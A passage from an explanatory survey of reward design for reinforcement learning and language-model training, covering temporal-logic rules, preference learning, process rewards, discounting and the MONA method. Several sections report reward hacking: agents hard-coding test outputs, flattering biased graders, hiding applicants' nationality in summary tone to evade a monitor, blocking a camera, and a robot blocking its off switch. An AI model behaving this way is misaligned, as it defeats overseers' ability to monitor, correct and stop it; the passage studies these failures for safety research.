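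Checking a finished specification is also difficult. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to check rules written in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL with time limits and numerical conditions. Each participant saw 30 small games of capture the flag, with rules that restricted how one team could move. They had to decide whether the rules guaranteed a win, allowed a loss, or were impossible to follow.

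Participants correctly judged whether a specification guaranteed a win 45% of the time on average. Half of the specifications did, so answering yes every time would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards approval. They were usually right about specifications that guaranteed a win, but wrong more than half the time when the rules allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped after finding one winning plan, instead of considering every plan the rules allowed.

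Translating the symbols into English or drawing the rules as a decision tree did not significantly change accuracy, although participants preferred the English. The 13 people who knew formal methods well tended to score higher, but they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that described formal specifications as understandable to humans, and found that none had tested this claim with people.

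### Experts writing per-step rewards

Ordinary rewards are hard to write too. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, gave 30 people with a background in reinforcement learning an hour to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent had to avoid hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have worked.

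Even so, 53% submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong for at least some positions of the food and water. Most participants (83%) chose reward values by ranking how good each situation was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, −1 for being both, and 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty. This ranking is sensible, but the best policy under it is to stay at the water and drink forever. The agent collects 0.3 on most steps there, whereas if it goes to the food, it risks becoming thirsty and losing a point on every step back.

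How well a reward function worked also depended on training settings such as the discount factor. With one reward function, the agent spent about 94,000 training steps without hunger when the discount factor was 0.8, but about 13,000 when it was 0.99. Booth and colleagues compared 5,196 reward functions and found that the ones that worked best with one discount factor were rarely the best with another. A formula's meaning doesn't depend on the discount factor, but the methods that turn formulas into rewards usually have their own settings to get right.

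None of these studies compares the two languages on the same task, so the 53% for rewards and the 47% for formulas don't show which is easier. The task with food and water needs no memory, and its participants could train agents and revise their numbers, while the students writing formulas could check only their syntax. The studies suggest that people make different mistakes in the two languages. People who write rewards forget that rewards accumulate, and people who write formulas make errors about when a condition applies. A richer language therefore probably replaces some mistakes with others.

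### Rules whose condition never arises

One mistake with formulas is particularly easy to miss. Suppose the office wants the courier to deliver every parcel it picks up, and writes

G (pickup → F delivery)

The arrow means "if … then", and in logic an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first part is false. A courier that never picks anything up therefore satisfies the formula. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. A courier that does its job but loses one parcel in a hundred runs satisfies the formula 99% of the time, so it is worse under this objective than the idle courier, which satisfies it every time.

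A reviewer could easily miss the problem, because the formula gives the right answer for an ordinary delivery. Adding "and F pickup" rules out the idle courier, but the robot can then pick up a single parcel and leave the rest.

The same mistake is more serious in a rule about the off switch:

G (pressed → X stopped)

The formula requires the courier to be stopped on the step after anyone presses the switch. If the courier pushes the chair in front of the switch, nobody can press it, and the courier satisfies the formula without stopping. Adding "and F pressed" makes things worse, because the courier then needs somebody to press the switch. The office could forbid moving the chair, but only if it anticipates this problem. It really wants people to be *able* to press the switch, which is a modal objective that LTL can't express.

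To test whether a trajectory satisfies a rule vacuously, one can replace the second part of the rule with something impossible. If the trajectory still satisfies the altered rule, the condition never arose. The test doesn't distinguish between cases where the robot prevented the condition and cases where it wouldn't have arisen anyway, so a person still has to check which happened.

### Translation from ordinary language

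If people write formulas badly, a language model could write them instead. *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) used the open model Gemma-4-31B to turn English instructions into reward machines. A typical instruction was to go to a red object, then a blue one, then a green one, while always avoiding triangles. The model first chose the events to track and then built the machine. Over 12 tasks with ten attempts each, 114 of the 120 machines were equivalent to the ones experts had written. When the model was given the experts' list of events instead of choosing its own, all 120 were equivalent.

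All six failures were malformed machines, a fairly harmless kind of error because software can often detect it. A well-formed machine with the wrong meaning would be worse, but none appeared. However, the instructions were short and precise, so the test shows only that the model can translate a clear request. It doesn't show that the model can work out what someone meant by a vague one, like the instruction that led OpenAI's o1 to ban the household robot from all pouring.

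A correct machine also needs correct labels. Parac and Ardon used a version of the model that can interpret images to label which events had occurred. They trained agents with machines written by experts, which separates labelling errors from translation errors. In a grid world where the labels were reliable, these agents completed the task with the forbidden triangles 95% of the time, compared with 15% for agents whose reward came from asking the model whether the whole task was complete.

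The labels were less reliable in a simulation of a robot arm that had to close a drawer and a window and then lock both. Agents succeeded 53% of the time with the model's labels and 97% with perfect ones. The agents that reached 53% kept probabilities over the machine's states and used facts about the environment, such as that a locked drawer can't open. Agents that treated every label as correct succeeded only 16% of the time.

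### Learning from comparisons

People may find it easier to judge behaviour than to describe it. In preference learning, they watch pairs of short clips and choose the better one, and an algorithm looks for a reward that explains their choices. Developers of language models use a version of this method. The usual model assumes that each clip has a score G, equal to the sum of its per-step rewards, and that

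probability of choosing clip 1 over clip 2 = 1 / (1 + e^−(G₁ − G₂))

Two clips with equal summed rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2.2 points gives the higher-scoring clip a 90% chance. Subramani and colleagues note that many reward-learning methods assume a per-step reward, including one that trained a simulated robot to do backflips.

The assumption that people's preferences depend on a sum of per-step rewards fails if people care about order. Suppose a courier robot has to visit a clean laboratory and a dusty workshop, which both open off the mailroom, and return to the mailroom after each visit. People always prefer it to visit the laboratory first, so that it doesn't carry dust in. If the state doesn't record where the robot has been, clips of the two routes contain exactly the same moves in a different order. Without discounting, they have the same sum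 under any per-step reward, so the preference model always predicts an even split, however many comparisons it is trained on. If the workshop is slightly quicker to reach and the robot discounts later rewards, it will go there first every time.

The model can also learn something misleading when people judge a clip by its worst moment. Suppose they watch ten-step clips of a robot that sometimes nearly hits someone, and answer equal numbers of two questions:

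| Comparison | What people choose | What the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| No near miss or one near miss | No near miss, 90% of the time | No near miss, 50.5% of the time |
| One near miss or ten near misses | Each half the time | One near miss, 54% of the time |

From the first question alone, the algorithm would learn a penalty of about 2.2 points per near miss. But people regard ten near misses as no worse than one, and a sum of penalties can match that only if the penalty for each near miss is zero. The penalty that best fits all the answers is about 0.02 points, less than a hundredth of the penalty learned from the first question. The robot therefore learns that near misses hardly matter, even though people answered consistently and clearly disliked them.

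*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) asked 50 people to compare pairs of clips, and used their 1,812 comparisons to test whether people judge a clip only by its total reward or also by how good a position it leads to. The instructions gave every reward in dollars and told participants to aim for the best financial outcome for a delivery vehicle. Adding up the dollars is the natural way to judge under those instructions, so we can't learn much from the data about how often people care about the order of events or the worst moment.

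### Scores with memory

Both examples become easy if the learned score can depend on the past. For the dusty courier, the score must depend on whether the robot has been in the workshop. For the near misses, it can subtract 2.2 points for the first one in a clip and nothing for any others, which matches both sets of answers exactly. A reward machine with two states could implement either score.

Researchers have built more flexible models for this purpose. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) treats a trajectory as a collection of steps with a single label, from which the learner must infer each step's contribution. Preference Transformer (2023) uses the kind of neural network behind language models to score each step in light of the earlier ones, and learns how much weight to give each step.

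This flexibility requires more data. If every step is either ordinary or a near miss, a per-step reward model only has to learn the difference between the two, but a model that can give every ten-step clip its own score has to learn 1,024 scores. Any realistic set of comparisons will leave many of those scores undetermined. A neural network's predictions for them will depend on its design and training, and may not match what people want.

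Short clips also hide differences that matter in long runs. Suppose one score subtracts 2.2 points for the first near miss and nothing for later ones. A second score resets after ten steps without a near miss, so the next near miss subtracts another 2.2 points. No ten-step clip can distinguish the two. But if a robot has a near miss every 50 steps for 1,000 steps, it loses 2.2 points under the first score and 44 under the second. The first score gives the robot no reason to avoid near misses after it has had one.

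One response is to choose the questions more carefully. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes a program that keeps a list of every formula up to a certain size that agrees with the user's answers so far. The program picks two formulas from the list, finds a run on which they disagree, and asks the user whether that run is acceptable. Either answer eliminates at least one formula. For example, one formula might require only that a delivery follows every pickup, while another also forbids a second pickup before the delivery. They disagree on a run with two pickups and then one delivery.

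In the worst case, the number of questions grows with the number of candidates that differ in meaning, because each answer might eliminate only one. In tests on 36 formulas, the program needed far fewer questions. After ten initial examples, it needed an average of 6.2 more when any sequence of events was possible, and 2.5 when it had to consider only runs possible in a particular environment. It found the right formula every time when it compared all the candidates, even when there were up to 5.1 million.

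All the answers came from a simulated user that never made a mistake. If a real person gave one wrong answer, the program would permanently remove the correct formula from its list. The program also needed to know roughly how long the correct formula was. Users can speed up the search with hints in ordinary language, such as "a delivery should follow every pickup." An incorrect hint does no lasting harm if the program uses it only to decide which candidates to compare first, but the program may settle on the wrong formula if it uses the hint to rule candidates out.

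Roy and Huang also describe a final check on fresh, randomly chosen runs. If the user labels 300 of them and the formula agrees every time, the user can be 95% confident that the formula is wrong on no more than about 1% of such runs. This check takes many more labels than finding the formula did, and a violation that occurs in one run in 10,000 would probably not appear in the 300 runs.

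## Rewards for whole trajectories in training language models

A language model's state already contains the past, so its reward can usually depend on the past without the extra memory that a robot often needs.

### The text as the state

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. In the usual formal description, which Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set out in the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, the state is the prompt x together with everything the model has written so far:

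sₜ = (x, y₁, y₂, …, yₜ₋₁)

When a language model generates text, the action is the next token, and the next state is the text so far plus that token. Each state therefore has exactly one history, as in Skalse and Abate's tree-shaped environments, so a reward at the end can be any function of the whole run. If the courier were a language model that wrote down every move, the badge check would be in the text, so a reward for delivering only after a check would be an ordinary per-step reward.

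A grade for a complete text is therefore formally Markov, even if it depends on the order of events or on the worst sentence. But it can't depend on anything the text leaves out. Many language models now act on the outside world through tools, and *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a model receives observations rather than the environment's full state. If an agent runs a clean-up script that prints "done", the text is the same whether the script deleted temporary files or a colleague's only copy of a report, and so is any reward computed from it. A guard that checks temporal rules against a record of tool calls can miss the difference for the same reason. The text also doesn't show whether anyone could have stopped the agent.

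### One reward at the end or one for each step

In the most common set-up, the model receives a single reward, r(x, y), for its complete response y:

reward at step t = r(x, y) if t is the last step, and 0 otherwise

The discount factor is usually 1, so the return from every step is r(x, y), as Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) explain in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*. For a maths problem, r might be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not, which makes the expected return equal to the probability of a correct answer. The reward can also come from software tests, a model fitted to people's comparisons, or another language model acting as a judge.

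A popular algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the results:

advantage of an attempt = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

If one of four attempts succeeds, its advantage is 1.5 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.5. Training then makes every token of the successful attempt more likely, including those in pointless or forbidden steps, and every token of the failed attempts less likely, including those in good steps. If all four fail, the model learns nothing from the task.

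Rewards for intermediate steps, often called process rewards, are meant to be more precise. Ma and colleagues trained agents to use a simulated set of apps, and reran each task's acceptance checks after every turn:

reward for a turn = 0.5 × (share of checks passed after the turn − share passed before it)

This is Bowling and colleagues' difference construction, with the share of checks passed as the score. If the task is to move one alarm and switch off two others, an agent that completes two of the three changes earns 0.33 in total instead of 0, and the credit goes to the turns in which it made them.

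A model with 4 billion parameters completed 71.5% of the standard test tasks after this training, compared with 66.3% after GRPO. When Ma and colleagues instead added the final share of checks to the reward at the end, the model completed 65.4%, even though both schemes gave every run the same total score. What an agent learns therefore depends on when the reward arrives as well as how it ranks complete runs.

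### What discounting does to length and success

Discounting makes training favour shorter runs. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, discounted only the reward for a correct answer, by the number K of tokens the model spent on reasoning:

return = γᴷ × (reward for correctness) + (reward for format)

If the discount factor γ is close enough to 1, the best policy provably has the highest possible chance of success and, among policies with that chance, the shortest successful answers on average. How close γ must be depends on the problem. Suppose one policy is right 90% of the time after 200 tokens and another is right 95% of the time after 300. The slower policy has a higher expected discounted reward when γ = 0.9999 (0.92 against 0.88), but a lower one when γ = 0.999 (0.70 against 0.74).

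The two studies got very different results:

| Study and model | Task | Change in length | Success without discounting | Success with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ayoub and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B | School maths (GSM8K) | −22% | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| Ayoub and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | School maths (GSM8K) | −13% | 80.9% | 81.1% |
| Ayoub and colleagues, Phi-4 | Olympiad problems | −33% | 36.9% | 35.7% |
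| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3.5 4B | Using apps | −9% | 71.5% | 68.5% |
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3.5 9B | Using apps | −20% | 78.2% | 68.2% |
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3.5 35B | Using apps | – | 78.7% | 65.1% |

(For the app tasks, the change in length is relative to agents trained with GRPO.)

The results are compatible. Ayoub and colleagues looked for the strongest discount that didn't lower accuracy in training, which partly explains why the success rates were nearly equal. In a separate test, heavier discounting lowered accuracy. Ma and colleagues used a fixed factor of 0.95 per turn, under which a success twenty turns away counts for 36% of its value. Their agents lost the most on medium and hard tasks, which need more turns.

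A discount also reduces an agent's reward as much for a careful turn as for a wasted one. If an agent can delete the right file without asking the user to confirm, asking only delays the reward. Neither study measured whether discounting removes such precautions, but the same incentive led the courier to skip its badge check.

### When the final result hides the route

A reward based only on the final result is the same whether the agent got there by an acceptable method or a forbidden one. A coding agent can pass a set of tests by solving the problem, or by finding out what outputs the tests expect and writing those into the program. Both methods earn the full reward, so training reinforces whichever one the agent finds.

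*Countdown-Code* (2026) found that, during training with automatically checked rewards, cheating began at about the time that true performance levelled off in two models and fell in two others. The cheating carried over to a separate set of programming problems, where it accounted for up to 14% of the solutions that passed the visible tests.

A reward on the whole trajectory can distinguish the two routes, but only if the grader sees the relevant steps and understands them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models with graders that had known biases, such as a tendency to score self-praise too highly. At some point in training, the unbiased score levelled off or fell while the biased score kept rising. In two other settings, the models never exploited the bias, probably because they rarely produced the behaviour it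 favoured.

Agents that have finished training also cheat often. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and agents took them more than half the time. A prompt that stressed valid methods lowered the rate by only about 6 percentage points, and DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated more when given this prompt. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), most models cheated more as games became harder, and instructions to obey the rules reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it. These tests compare finished models, so they can't show how much the structure of the training reward contributed to the cheating.

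### Experiments that vary the reward

Two experiments do isolate it to some extent. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained a model to edit film trailers with software tools. The finished edit received an outcome score, and in some versions a separate language model also graded every turn:

| Training reward | Average outcome score | Runs cut off before finishing | Tool calls per run |
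|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.284 | 1.5% | 61 |
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 0.3% | 52 |
| Outcome plus turn grades | 0.334 | 44.1% | 166 |
| Outcome plus turn grades that fade to zero | 0.447 | 6.2% | 100 |

The turn grades encouraged the agent to inspect the footage and reason about it, which helped at first. But when the weight on these grades stayed constant, the agent kept gathering evidence until it used up its allowance, often without submitting an edit. Its turn grades continued to rise as its outcome score fell. Zhao and colleagues therefore faded out the turn grades between training updates 20 and 30 of 50. This preserved most of the early benefit, particularly on the longest type of task, where the score was 0.293, against 0.201 with the outcome reward alone.

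Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, kept the step grades and changed how they combine. In place of the sum, their objective is

maximise the expected value of min(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ)

so a solution is only as good as its worst step. If three steps score 2, 2 and −1, the sum is 3 and the minimum is −1. Another harmless paragraph that scores 2 raises the sum to 5 but leaves the minimum where it was.

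Training a maths model on the sum of the scores collapsed by step 25. The sum favours high-scoring passages of thinking over attempts at a solution, which might contain a mistake. By step 80 the model averaged about 30 on five maths benchmarks, down from 39.5 before training. With the minimum score instead, training was stable for more than 200 steps and the best average was 49.3.

But at training step 270 this model also began to exploit the grader. It gave irrelevant replies such as "Thank you", or empty ones, and the grader scored these highly because its score for each step didn't take into account that nothing followed. Checking the final answers for a tenth of the problems kept training stable, and the average rose to 53.3.

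The minimum only looks non-additive, because it is a score on the whole text, like the square root of the return. With the minimum, good steps can't make up for a bad one, which is a property that prohibitions need. But it doesn't protect against a grader that mistakes a bad step for a good one, as Cheng and colleagues found.

### MONA: one step plus an overseer's forecast

Most alternatives to per-step rewards, such as reward machines and temporal logic, let a designer express more. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) argue for a narrower objective in *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"). The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns an undeserved reward through two or more steps that work only in combination.

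An ordinary agent picks the action with the highest

reward now + expected sum of later rewards

whereas a MONA agent picks the action with the highest

reward now + approval

Approval is an overseer's forecast of how useful an action will be for the rest of the task, made without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer.

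The courier robot loses 1 point immediately by pushing the chair in front of the off switch and saves 6 later on average, so ordinary training favours the push. Under MONA, the later 6 points don't count towards the push. An overseer who sees no reason to move the chair gives the push no approval, so it is worth −1 and the robot leaves the chair alone. The overseer doesn't have to notice that the chair would block the switch. But an overseer who based approval on a forecast of the robot's points would approve the push, so approval has to reflect what the overseer wants.

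Farquhar and colleagues make the argument precise with a causal diagram. An ordinary agent has an incentive to influence every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to influence only the immediate result, reward and approval. A MONA agent could therefore still try to mislead the overseer about the present action.

The restriction doesn't have to make the agent worse. If approval equals the value of continuing with an optimal policy, a MONA agent that optimises perfectly is optimal too. If approval equals the value of letting an expert continue, the agent does at least as well as the expert. In practice, performance depends on how good the overseer's forecasts are.

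### Three tests of MONA

The tests used two tasks for a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and one small grid:

| Task | Available trick | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then the program | Write correct tests that are trivially easy to pass | High measured reward, poor results on hidden tests | Lower measured reward, better results on hidden tests |
| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Hide the nationality in the wording | Decisions depended on nationality | Decisions did not depend on nationality |
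| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | Block the camera and push in two boxes | Used the trick | Did the task as intended |

In the language-model tasks, both methods received the same rewards at each step and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also trained the first. Grading each step was therefore not enough to prevent cheating, because ordinary training still rewarded a first step that made the second easier to exploit.

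The loan task shows that a grader can read a whole text and still miss the behaviour it is meant to penalise. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time. A monitor read each summary and penalised any mention of nationality. The agent with ordinary training almost never triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than is possible without information about nationality.

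It did this through the tone of its summaries. The summary for a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 included the favorable phrase "very low debt-to-income ratio", while the one for an English applicant with identical finances included the warning "very little disposable income". When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in the applications, this agent's score fell sharply, but the MONA agent's didn't.

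The monitor probably didn't cause the agent to hide the information. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, but the agent still encoded nationality indirectly. They suspect that the model tended to avoid mentioning nationality even before training.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from the original data for neural-network agents on the grid. The ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of runs and did the task as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9%.

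All three tasks had a known trick built in, and the language-model tasks lasted only two steps. For the programming task, Farquhar and colleagues also told the model to be a bad programmer, so that training had something to improve. The tests show that the mechanism works, but not how often it would matter in ordinary training.

### What MONA costs and where it fails

A MONA agent won't learn a good strategy that the overseer can't recognise as good. The standard example is "Move 37", which DeepMind's AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer probably wouldn't have approved it beforehand. Farquhar and colleagues accept this loss in exchange for also excluding bad strategies that nobody understands. In early 2025 they thought MONA was probably unnecessary for existing systems and recommended better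 monitoring first.

MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the agent could still write the expected outputs directly into its program in the second step, and a chatbot can flatter its user in a single reply. Designers therefore have to make the steps small enough for an overseer to judge, which becomes harder as agents do more in each step.

Approval must not depend on results either. In a variant of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model finished each run, and the outcome of the copy's decision served as the approval. The agent learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summaries, and the cheating returned. Asking people to forecast the agent's reward could cause the same problem, because they might notice the hidden nationality and predict a high score.

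Designers can also choose a horizon between one step and the whole run. In the grid, agents that optimised over more steps were more likely to block the camera. But when approval was noisy, agents with a very short horizon often failed at the task, while a somewhat longer horizon let them succeed without cheating. No horizon is guaranteed to prevent cheating in general, since an agent may take the first step of a trick for some other reason and only then find that it can exploit the trick.

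Heath replaced the perfect approval in the grid with a learned version, equal to the predicted probability of intended behaviour minus that of cheating. The best agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of runs. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and an agent that rarely accomplishes anything has little opportunity to cheat. The learned approval also required examples labelled as cheating, whereas MONA's main attraction is that the overseer doesn't have to recognise cheating.
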